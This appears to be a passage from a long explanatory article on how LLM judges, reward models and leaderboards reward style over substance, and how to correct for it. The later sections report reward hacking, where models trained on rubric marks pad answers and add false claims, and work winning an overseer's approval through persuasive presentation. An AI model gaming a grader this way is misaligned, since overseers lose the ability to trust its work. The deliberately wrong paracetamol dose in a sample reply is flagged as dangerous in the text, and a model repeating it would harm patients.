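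To check that a rewrite preserves the original's claims, a grader can list the claims in both versions, including their qualifications, and compare the lists to find any that were dropped or added. *SlopShape* (2026) used an LLM judge to compare 1,450 web posts with rewritten versions, and reports that 98.2% of the final blog posts kept every claim.

Looser comparisons are less useful because they can miss changes in meaning. In *IdeaLens*, a similarity model rated 99.2% of the original outline items closer in meaning to their own paraphrase than to any other. But "The drug may help" is also closer to "The drug helps" than to a sentence about bridges, so a rewriter could delete every "may" and still score well.

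People should also check a sample of the rewrites. Human annotators examined 40 of the plain rewrites that Ji and colleagues used and found that 95% kept the scientific substance. That is a good result for an experiment that averages over hundreds of ideas, but the other 5% matter more when each piece of work is judged individually, as grant applications are.

Rewriting needs extra care when the score is used to train a model. If the rewriter turns "the bridge opened in the early 1930s" into "the bridge opened in 1932", the model gets credit for a fact it didn't supply, and may learn to leave such gaps for the rewriter to fill. One safeguard is to have the grader point to the sentences in the rewrite that earned marks, then check that the original made the same claims.

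## Correcting scores for style by prompts, statistics and training

A developer who doesn't want to risk changing an output by rewriting it can correct the grading instead. They can do this in the judge's instructions, in the statistics that turn verdicts into a ranking, or in the training of a reward model.

### Prompts and judging procedures

The easiest correction is to tell the judge to ignore style. The essay graders that Jadhav and colleagues tested were given such an instruction but still penalised casual language, and the tailored instructions in SciStyleBench barely reduced the average style bias. Changing how the judge works might be more effective.

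Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, using five models available in 2025. One makes the judge analyse both answers step by step before giving a verdict. Another shows each pair twice, in opposite orders, and calls a tie if the verdicts disagree. A combined procedure uses both of these and a rubric with five criteria. For the pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type), Soumik calculated

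bias = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose.

With a simple prompt, the style bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The bias towards the first answer was at most 0.04.

Step-by-step analysis gave the most consistent reduction, but it left most of the bias in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show why a developer should measure more than one thing:

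| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simple prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Preference for markdown | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Preference for longer answers | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The combined procedure raised agreement with people by 11.5 points, but the preference for markdown grew slightly and a mild preference for short answers became a mild preference for long ones. GPT-4o's preference for length also rose, from −0.04 to 0.28. A judge can therefore predict human choices better without becoming less sensitive to style.

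The agreement figures come from 400 comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined procedure agreed with the human verdicts most often, at 71.0%, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. People had called 24% of the comparisons ties, and on those a judge got credit only if it also called a tie. On LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, because the tie rule discarded correct verdicts.

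The preference for markdown counts as bias only to the extent that readers don't share it. The human average of 57% is uncertain. It has a margin of error of about 13 points and comes from only two people (one of them Soumik), who agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs. Even if the true rate were 70%, it would be far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% but close to Llama's 73%. So the evidence of bias is good for the Gemini models and weak for Llama.

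Soumik recommends either putting all answers into the same format or telling judges to disregard formatting, but did not test the instruction.

### Adjusting verdicts to match human votes

Another option is to adjust the judge's verdict afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) starts with a judge that estimates how likely people are to prefer the first of two answers. A second model then compares these estimates with real human votes and looks for kinds of comparison where the judge is consistently wrong.

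Suppose, for example, that the judge is about 80% confident in a group of answers that are all much longer than their rivals, but people choose only 65% of them. The second model learns to lower the judge's confidence in such cases to about 65%. More exactly, let Y be 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they didn't, and let f be the judge's probability. For each group and each band of confidence, the method tries to bring

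the average of (Y − f)

close to zero. It doesn't need a list of the groups, because it searches for them in a numerical summary of how the two answers differ.

Across five sets of comparisons, the adjustment reduced length-related error by a median of about 60%, while no rival method reduced it by more than about 22%. Accuracy rose by an average of about 4.6 percentage points. Telling the second model which answer was longer reduced the length-related error by a further 32% on average, so naming a known bias is worthwhile even when the method might detect it without being told.

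But the adjusted judge learned from human votes, so if the voters overrate long answers, it will too. That is fine for predicting what people will choose, but a developer who wants to ignore length has to correct the human votes as well.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. If σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, then

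P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists, and each γ measures how much the corresponding difference affects votes. A statistical fit estimates the model strengths β and the style effects γ together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

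Each z starts as the difference between the two answers on a feature, divided by their total. An extra 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, than between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that their effects are comparable.

Suppose A is slightly stronger than B, with β_A − β_B = 0.1, and A's longer, better-formatted answer contributes another 0.2. Then A wins with probability

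σ(0.1 + 0.2) = σ(0.3) ≈ 57%.

If the two answers had the same style, the prediction would be

σ(0.1) ≈ 52.5%.

Most of A's lead came from style.

Length had the largest effect in the 2024 votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. A feature's coefficient can therefore include the effect of anything correlated with it that the formula leaves out.

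The correction changed some models' ranks considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top model, an early version of GPT-4o, stayed first. These changes show how much a ranking based on votes can depend on presentation.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had already applied a similar correction to an LLM judge. It estimates how the judge's preference depends on the difference in length, then predicts the result as if both answers were equally long. It divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies tanh, which flattens out, so a gap of three standard deviations counts for hardly more than a gap of two. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* included length control among the rival methods it tested, but it measured error against human votes, so its tests don't show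 how well length control removes the effect of length itself.

A judge can also misjudge answers of equal length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) introduced SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests. They found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and concluded that the judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The result concerns an earlier generation of judges, but it is a good reason to check a corrected ranking against tests that don't depend on preferences.

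### How leaderboards control for style now

*Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, includes a version of Bradley–Terry for style control. In 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to control for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made an exception in August 2025 and returned the leaderboard for models that search the web to plain Bradley–Terry, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study the difference first. A style coefficient from one kind of task may be wrong for another.

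Arena also uses terms to correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

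Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Its answers often arrived without markdown, and Scale AI had shown them unchanged. The missing markdown was partly due to a fault in the connection between the model and the website, so correcting for it clearly made the ranking fairer.

### Training reward models to ignore surface changes

A leaderboard can subtract the effect of style after votes are collected. But a reward model has to give usable scores while another model is training against it, so developers try to build the correction into the reward model.

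Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, begin with the same ideal as style-invariance: the reward should stay the same when only an irrelevant feature such as length changes. Training on this condition directly would require the same answer at many lengths, which is hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead sort the existing answers into bins by length and add a penalty when the rewards in different bins have different distributions:

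loss = usual preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bins).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If short answers mostly get rewards near 2 and long ones near 5, the penalty pushes the two distributions closer together. Wang and colleagues report that the method reduced biases including those towards longer answers and towards agreeing with the user.

They point out that equal distributions are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. A reward model could add a point for length in cooking questions and deduct one in legal questions. The two effects might cancel within each bin, in which case the model would pass even though length affected every score.

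The penalty can also underrate long answers if they are better on average, because it pushes long and short answers toward the same distribution of scores. A second version of the method compares the distributions separately among answers that people preferred and answers they rejected. Long answers can then score higher overall if people preferred them more often.

*DynaCF* uses rewrites to find the training examples that are most likely to teach a bias. For each pair, it computes the margin m, which is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. It then neutralises some surface feature of the preferred answer and computes the margin again. The sensitivity s is the average change in the margin, plus an extra penalty if the preference reverses. The example then counts in training with weight

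w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing bullet points lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, then s = 0.4 and the example gets a weight of 0.6. A pair whose margin hardly changes keeps nearly its full weight, even if the preferred answer is longer and better formatted.

The gains were largest on the hard examples in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. In these examples, style is a poor guide to the better answer. Accuracy on them rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on easy examples hardly changed. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The correction therefore stopped style from misleading the smaller model more often than not, but did not make it good at recognising the better answer.

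*DynaCF*'s results depended heavily on when it measured sensitivity. Measuring it only once, before training, reduced accuracy on the hard examples to 38.5%, lower than with no correction. An untrained reward model hasn't learned which cues to rely on, so its sensitivities are poor predictors of which examples will cause trouble later. The method also depends on its rewrites, which follow fixed rules and may sometimes remove useful information, and it tests only the preferred answer in each pair.

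### Does controlling for style remove merit as well?

The main objection to all these corrections is that style may be a sign of quality, or a cause of it. An answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and headings may help a reader find the right step in repair instructions. In such cases, removing everything associated with length or headings from a score also removes some credit for quality.

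LMSYS accepts this point. Its analysis observes votes without experimenting on the answers, so it can't separate a taste for length from a preference for the better explanations that long answers may contain. The earlier example can show the size of the problem. Suppose that, of the 0.2 that style contributed, 0.08 came from a pure taste for length and formatting and 0.12 from A's answer being more complete. The fair prediction is then

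σ(0.1 + 0.12) = σ(0.22) ≈ 55.5%.

The uncorrected 57% gives A too much credit, and the corrected 52.5% gives it too little.

Loading time in Scale AI's data is a harder case. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from 2nd to 7th. But the thinking versions of Claude also beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If the extra reasoning causes both the delay and the better answer, correcting for the delay removes part of a real improvement.

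One reply is to estimate the effect of style by experiment. A developer can use paired rewrites to measure the taste for style alone and subtract only that, which would be 0.08 instead of 0.2 in the example. The RATE experiments suggest that the distinction matters, since rewriting each answer twice showed a much smaller effect of length than comparing long answers with short ones. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials for the same reason.

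*DynaCF* reduces the weight of an example only if the reward model's preference depends on length or formatting, rather than penalising those features themselves. This protects a long answer that is also better, as long as the rewrite keeps what made it better.

The objection is also weaker in training than in ranking. Even if long answers are usually better today, length becomes a poorer sign of quality once a model learns to pad its answers for reward.

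These replies don't apply when presentation helps the reader. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown over prose for every mathematics question, but their bias in creative writing was only 0.25 and 0.00 respectively. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability for technical answers. That is plausible but doesn't explain why they never preferred the prose. If readability is part of the task, the developer should count it as substance and measure how much formatting helps actual readers, for example by timing how long they take to find a fact.

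Without such evidence, it is sensible to publish the ranking both with and without style control. The ranking without control counts the whole effect of style as merit, the ranking with control counts none of it, and the truth usually lies between them. It can lie outside that range if voters dislike long answers as such but choose them anyway for their content. In 2024, GPT-4o came first in both rankings, but Grok-2-mini came 6th in one and 18th in the other, so judging how good it was required other evidence.

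### Ranking models and judging a single answer

A statistical correction can be good enough for ranking models. A leaderboard averages thousands of votes, so it doesn't matter much if the correction is too large for some answers and too small for others, unless the errors favour a particular model. If one model writes long answers because it is thorough and another because it repeats itself, the same deduction for length is unfair to the first, and collecting more votes won't fix that. The correction works best when a feature means roughly the same thing for every model and the formula includes the features that influence voters most.

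Judging a single answer is different because no other answers offset the error. Suppose two replies to a medical question are each 200 words longer than a standard reply. One uses the extra words to warn about a dangerous drug interaction, and the other repeats its introduction. A correction based on length lowers both scores by the same amount.

Adjusting a judge's confidence has a similar limit. If the judge gives each of a hundred long answers an 80% chance of being preferred and people prefer 65 of them, lowering each figure to 65% makes the average right but doesn't identify the 35 answers that people rejected. The method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* can use finer groups, but it still corrects averages and doesn't establish what caused any particular verdict.

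A company choosing between two chatbots can therefore reasonably use a style-controlled ranking, especially if the order is the same without the control. But a student whose essay got a low mark needs someone to assess the essay's content.

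## Grading essays and advice with rubrics and expert readers

Examiners have been trying to mark the content of essays fairly for about a century. In 1969 Jon Marshall and Jerry Powers told trainee teachers to mark copies of an essay on content alone. The copies differed only in handwriting, spelling and grammar, but these differences still affected the marks. In 2011 Steve Graham, Karen Harris and Michael Hebert pooled the results of many such experiments and found that less legible copies got lower marks than legible copies of the same text. Typed copies also got lower marks than handwritten ones, perhaps because mistakes are easier to see in type.

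Early essay-scoring programs relied on presentation even more. Ellis Page's 1966 program, Project Essay Grade, couldn't assess an argument, so it counted features that tend to accompany good writing, such as length, commas and long words. Page called these "proxes", short for approximations. The program agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, because students who wrote long essays with varied vocabulary usually argued better too.

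That relationship no longer holds when people write specifically to get a high score from the program. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay. A commercial scoring program gave 5.4 out of 6 to one that began "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." Educational Testing Service, whose own program also gave BABEL essays high scores, later built a detector for them, but detecting one generator's essays doesn't enable a program to check whether an argument makes sense.

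The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the general problem a name. A construct is whatever a test is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from something else. If the sources are unrelated,

variance of scores = variance from the construct + construct-irrelevant variance + random error.

Suppose the variance in essay scores is 100, with 60 from the quality of the argument, 25 from handwriting and 15 from chance. Averaging the scores of five markers reduces the variance from chance to 3, but the 25 from handwriting remains if all five prefer neat writing. Messick warned of such irrelevant influences on scores, and also of the opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it should measure. Rubrics for AI outputs can have both faults.

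### A procedure with two scores

1. **Separate content from communication.** For an essay, content includes the evidence and the reasoning, while communication includes clarity and tone.
2. **Make each criterion a yes-or-no question about one thing.** "Is the essay persuasive?" invites a general impression. "Does it give a reason for rejecting the main objection?" is easier to answer consistently.
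3. **Mark the criteria independently.** An LLM judge can take each one in a separate call, without seeing its other marks. People can mark content and communication in separate sittings, or different people can do each.
4. **Report two scores.** Whoever needs a single number can choose the weights and publish them.
5. **Compare the marks with those of experts who don't know who wrote the work.** The experts should also mark some of the same work as each other, to show how much agreement is possible.

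Raw agreement can mislead in the last step. If a typical reply meets 90% of the criteria, two markers who each said "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement of 90% would give κ = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive.

### Marking a reply about painkillers

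Suppose a 68-year-old who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Reply A is friendly and fluent:

"It's best not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor or pharmacist agrees, because together they make serious bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. You can take two 500 mg tablets up to eight times a day. I hope your knee feels better soon!"

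[Note: The paracetamol dose in this sample is wrong and dangerous. It is twice the usual adult daily maximum.]

Reply B is curt:

"You shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your GP or pharmacist says so, because it makes serious bleeding more likely. You can take paracetamol instead, at the dose on the packet. If you need it for more than a few days, you should tell your warfarin clinic, because it can raise your INR. If you have black stools, you should go to A&E immediately."

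The rubric below is invented, and a clinician would need to review a real one.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees? | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Says the combination makes serious bleeding more likely? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol instead? | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to tell the clinic if paracetamol is needed for more than a few days? | 2 | No | Yes |
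| Names a sign of bleeding that needs urgent help? | 5 | No | Yes |
| **Content score** | **20** | **13 (65%)** | **20 (100%)** |
| Answers the question at the start? | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only terms this reader will understand? | 3 | Yes | No |
| Has a considerate tone? | 3 | Yes | No |
| **Communication score** | **10** | **10 (100%)** | **4 (40%)** |

If the developer added up the scores, Reply A would get 23 out of 30 and Reply B 24, so they would look almost equally good. The separate scores show that B has much better content and needs rewriting.

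The rubric also has no criterion for the dose, which is the worst problem with Reply A. Two 500 mg tablets eight times a day is 8 grams of paracetamol, twice the usual adult maximum, and could cause fatal liver damage. A 10-point penalty for an unsafe dose would reduce A's content score to 3 out of 20, but points earned elsewhere can still make up for a dangerous mistake under a penalty system. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by giving zero to any response with a safety-critical error.

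### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench applies this kind of rubric on a large scale. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The criteria fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

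Scoring each category separately shows differences that a total would hide. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that its system raised the score for context awareness from 0.23 to 0.50 and for communication from 0.54 to 0.65, but for accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.69. A second judge, o3, gave very similar scores.

Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored doctors on HealthBench in April 2025. But a grade that adds up points for everything a reply includes may favour a model that writes at length over a busy doctor who answers in three sentences.

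The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, which *MDIA* (2026) says came from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. It adjusts scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the length-adjusted score for this reason. The clinical reasoning benchmark that gives zero for dangerous errors makes a similar adjustment. It compares each reply with the median length of ten models' replies, which is 1,151 characters for standardised cases. Longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain them, but a reply with a dangerous error stays at zero.

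Rubrics may not always need this correction. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two families had similar average scores of 0.868 and 0.875. Longer answers to a question probably scored higher because they covered more of the criteria, not because they were wordier. These answers were only a few hundred characters long, however. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), rubric-based choices generally became less accurate when the worse answer was longer or had markdown formatting, most of all in chat and safety questions. This was partly because some rubrics contained stylistic criteria that the user's request didn't call for.

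### One rubric or many separate questions?

Splitting a grade into many small decisions, as the procedure above does, can make a grader less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using a rubric. It measures how far five language models' scores were from experts' scores on four collections of work.

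Giving the model one complete rubric in a single call usually worked best. On 235 school essays, GPT-4o's average error was 11.9% of the scale with the complete rubric and 15.5% when it marked smaller criteria separately. GPT-4.1 did about equally well both ways (13.4% and 13.6%). When GPT-4.1 judged whether a model had complied with a harmful request, splitting the rubric raised its error much more, from 9.8% to 23.5%.

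Those results are evidence against splitting criteria by default, but they aren't conclusive. A language model wrote the smaller criteria, and an algorithm chose their weights using artificial examples. The procedure is closer to another method in the report, which checked a list of items one at a time. On biology questions with expert-written lists of 1 to 22 items, checking the items separately reduced the error of three smaller models but slightly increased that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The samples were small, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The models were also fairly old.

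More importantly, the essay experts gave each essay one holistic mark from 1 to 6, so a grader can match that mark partly by reacting to spelling and vocabulary as the experts did. Dev and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than three non-experts, who marked 47 of the essays after some training, but that result may also reflect shared reactions to style.

The evidence is better for separating the main dimensions. Wu and Aji's graders had rated false answers above short or ungrammatical ones. They found that scoring each dimension separately significantly improved LLM grading, especially for factual accuracy, but didn't significantly help crowd workers. A reasonable compromise is to use one complete rubric for content and another for communication, in separate calls, and to split further only if that improves agreement with experts.

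### When one impression affects every mark

A marker who likes an essay's opening may give it higher marks for evidence, structure and grammar. Testing specialists call this the halo effect. It defeats the purpose of separate scores, because a polished style can raise the content score too.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of 12 LLM essay graders, looked for this halo effect in 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 American school essays. It measured halo by how closely a grader's separate marks moved together after allowing for the quality of the essay. The planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people, but the models and the people had marked different essays on different scales. On the same American essays, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human markers, and the paper treats the question as open.

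When six of the cheaper models marked each quality in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

The audit's clearest result was that the models differed in severity, meaning how harshly they scored overall. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On the American essays, the models were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, compared with about 1% for the trained pair. Severity isn't a response to style, but it matters whenever a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting its scores to match 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but then it wrongly passed 16%.

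A grader's severity can also change without warning. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader lowered the average mark by 133 points. Before switching graders, anyone tracking students or models over time should therefore have the new grader re-mark some old work.

Some judges barely respond to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. A judge that answers "yes" to both "Does the reply recommend seeing a doctor?" and its opposite is probably grading its general impression of the reply. Adding a few reversed criteria to any rubric is an easy way to test for this.

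### Expert comparisons in GDPval

Experts can compare two pieces of work and say which they would rather have, instead of marking each against criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average for the 220 tasks in the public set.

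Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. We can learn little about presentation from the small gap between those figures, because the experts were free to consider style, format and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, so a developer's choice of model might reasonably depend on whether they wanted an attractive presentation or correct calculations.

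Formatting was the main reason that GPT-5 lost. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to check its work, look at its files as images and avoid excess words. The prompt removed the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Because the prompt also asked for correctness checks, the higher win rate can't be credited to formatting alone. Some formatting also matters for more than looks in this kind of work, since a client can't use a chart if a black square covers the figures.

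The experts may also have guessed who wrote what. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the experts with LLM judges, hid the authors' identities and balanced the order of the two pieces. Three judges agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of cases, slightly more often than the experts did. That agreement doesn't show that the judges would choose what a client would.

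### Errors that the rubric doesn't mention

The dangerous dose in Reply A illustrates a common fault in real rubrics. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to medical questions and inserted one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69.2% of the time.

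On all three benchmarks tested, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered answer. Farrow and colleagues reported the share of pairs in which the original won, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and HealthBench scored only 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, scored barely above chance. The rubrics caught treatment errors fairly well, since their writers could anticipate them, but often missed wrong doses. Messick's term for this is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure.

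Fact-checking the claims in a reply catches many of these errors. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs that had tied and searched for evidence on each claim. This check rejected the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also rejected at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and some of those claims may have been true. For medical advice, it makes sense to use both methods and have a clinician examine the claims that fail.

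Other faults lie in how criteria award points. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) studied criteria that combine several requirements. If a criterion asks for "at least one" of four things, a reply that includes one gets full marks. If it asks for "all" of them, a reply with three gets nothing. Splitting these criteria and dividing the points among the parts changed scores by as much as 15.9 points on the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, but the ranking of six models stayed the same.

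The original rule is sometimes right. One clear warning sign may be all that Reply A needed, and a list of ten could be worse. Only someone who knows the criterion's purpose can decide whether the rule is right, and language models are a poor substitute. The judges that Dixit and Hosseini used agreed well on whether replies met the criteria (κ of 0.74 to 0.88), but poorly on which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30).

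### Rewarding mention, and training to the list

A criterion such as "Discusses bleeding risk" gives "Consider the bleeding risk" the same credit as an explanation that would stop someone from taking the wrong tablet, even though the designer wanted to reward understanding. Rubrics that run as programs can make this worse. One that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for HealthBench, described in *ExecRubrics* (2026), combines keyword coverage, readability signals and checks for disclaimers with rules for matters such as urgent symptoms. Such a program is fast and consistent, but some of these signals resemble Page's proxes, and a model could learn to include the keywords without a meaningful explanation.

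Graders do better to look for things that are hard to produce without understanding. They could check whether a reply about two medicines says what will happen if the patient takes both, or whether an essay's conclusion would change if its main evidence were false. Follow-up questions also help, because a writer who understands an argument can apply it to a new case.

Training makes these weaknesses more serious. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science questions, using a judge's rubric marks as the reward. With a weak judge, the reward kept rising while the scores from three stronger judges levelled off. The answer met only part of the criterion in 36.0% of the wrongly awarded marks, and merely covered the right topic in another 21.1%.

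A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but didn't solve the problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, a panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Its ratings out of seven showed why:

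| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between the weighting and these changes a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

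The panel's verdicts without rubrics can also be wrong, and they could reflect a dislike of long answers. But many LLM judges are biased toward long answers, and the drop in factual correctness is probably not just a matter of taste. A developer who trains on a rubric should give substantial weight to false claims and irrelevant material, and should regularly show samples to experts who haven't seen the rubric. If the rubric score rises while the experts' opinion falls, the model is learning to satisfy the rubric's items rather than to write better answers.

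### Grading tone and clarity for a particular reader

Advice has to suit the person who receives it, so a grader shouldn't ignore its presentation altogether. Tone, plain wording, order and length usually belong in the communication score. A grader can identify such features by imagining a different reader with the same medical problem. A pharmacist would understand "INR", a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and might prefer Reply B to Reply A even without the dosing error. The facts about warfarin would be the same, so B's content score should stay at 20 while its communication score rises.

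The grader should grade some features that look like tone as content. For example, "You can safely take this" and "Ask your pharmacist before you take this" recommend different actions. A missing warning or a failure to ask about other medicines should also count as a content error, however kind the reply is.

A doctor is the right person to judge whether medical advice is sound, but may not notice which words confuse a patient. Asking people like the intended reader what they would do next and when they would seek urgent help shows whether they understood the advice, which is more useful than asking whether it seemed clear. Correct advice could still cause harm if patients misunderstand it, so it is safer to require a minimum score for both soundness and clarity than to let one make up for the other.

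How much communication should count in an essay's grade depends on the assignment. A language teacher may give half the marks for grammar and style, while a history teacher testing whether students understand the causes of a war may give none. LLM graders have taken points off informal essays even when told to ignore style, so a history teacher who uses one should check the content score with paired rewrites.

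## Supervising open-ended work when no check is independent of presentation

A clinician can mark a reply about warfarin because doctors already know what good advice is. Nobody yet knows whether a new research proposal will work or whether a company should move its factory, and few people would redo a 200-page analysis to grade it. In these cases the overseer (the person or model that approves the work) knows the work mainly through the author's account. A persuasive account can win approval for weak work, as it did with many of the research ideas in SciStyleBench.

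Experienced readers often disagree about such work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, labelled with researchers' preferences. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they felt strongly confident about. Even so, a researcher agrees with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), eleven leading models sorted management research pitches into four tiers of quality. Their average accuracy was 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

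### What training on approval rewards

Training a model on an overseer's approval can make it more persuasive faster than it makes it correct. Suppose a share q of the model's proposals are sound, and the overseer approves a share t of the sound ones and a share f of the unsound ones. The approval rate is

A = q × t + (1 − q) × f.

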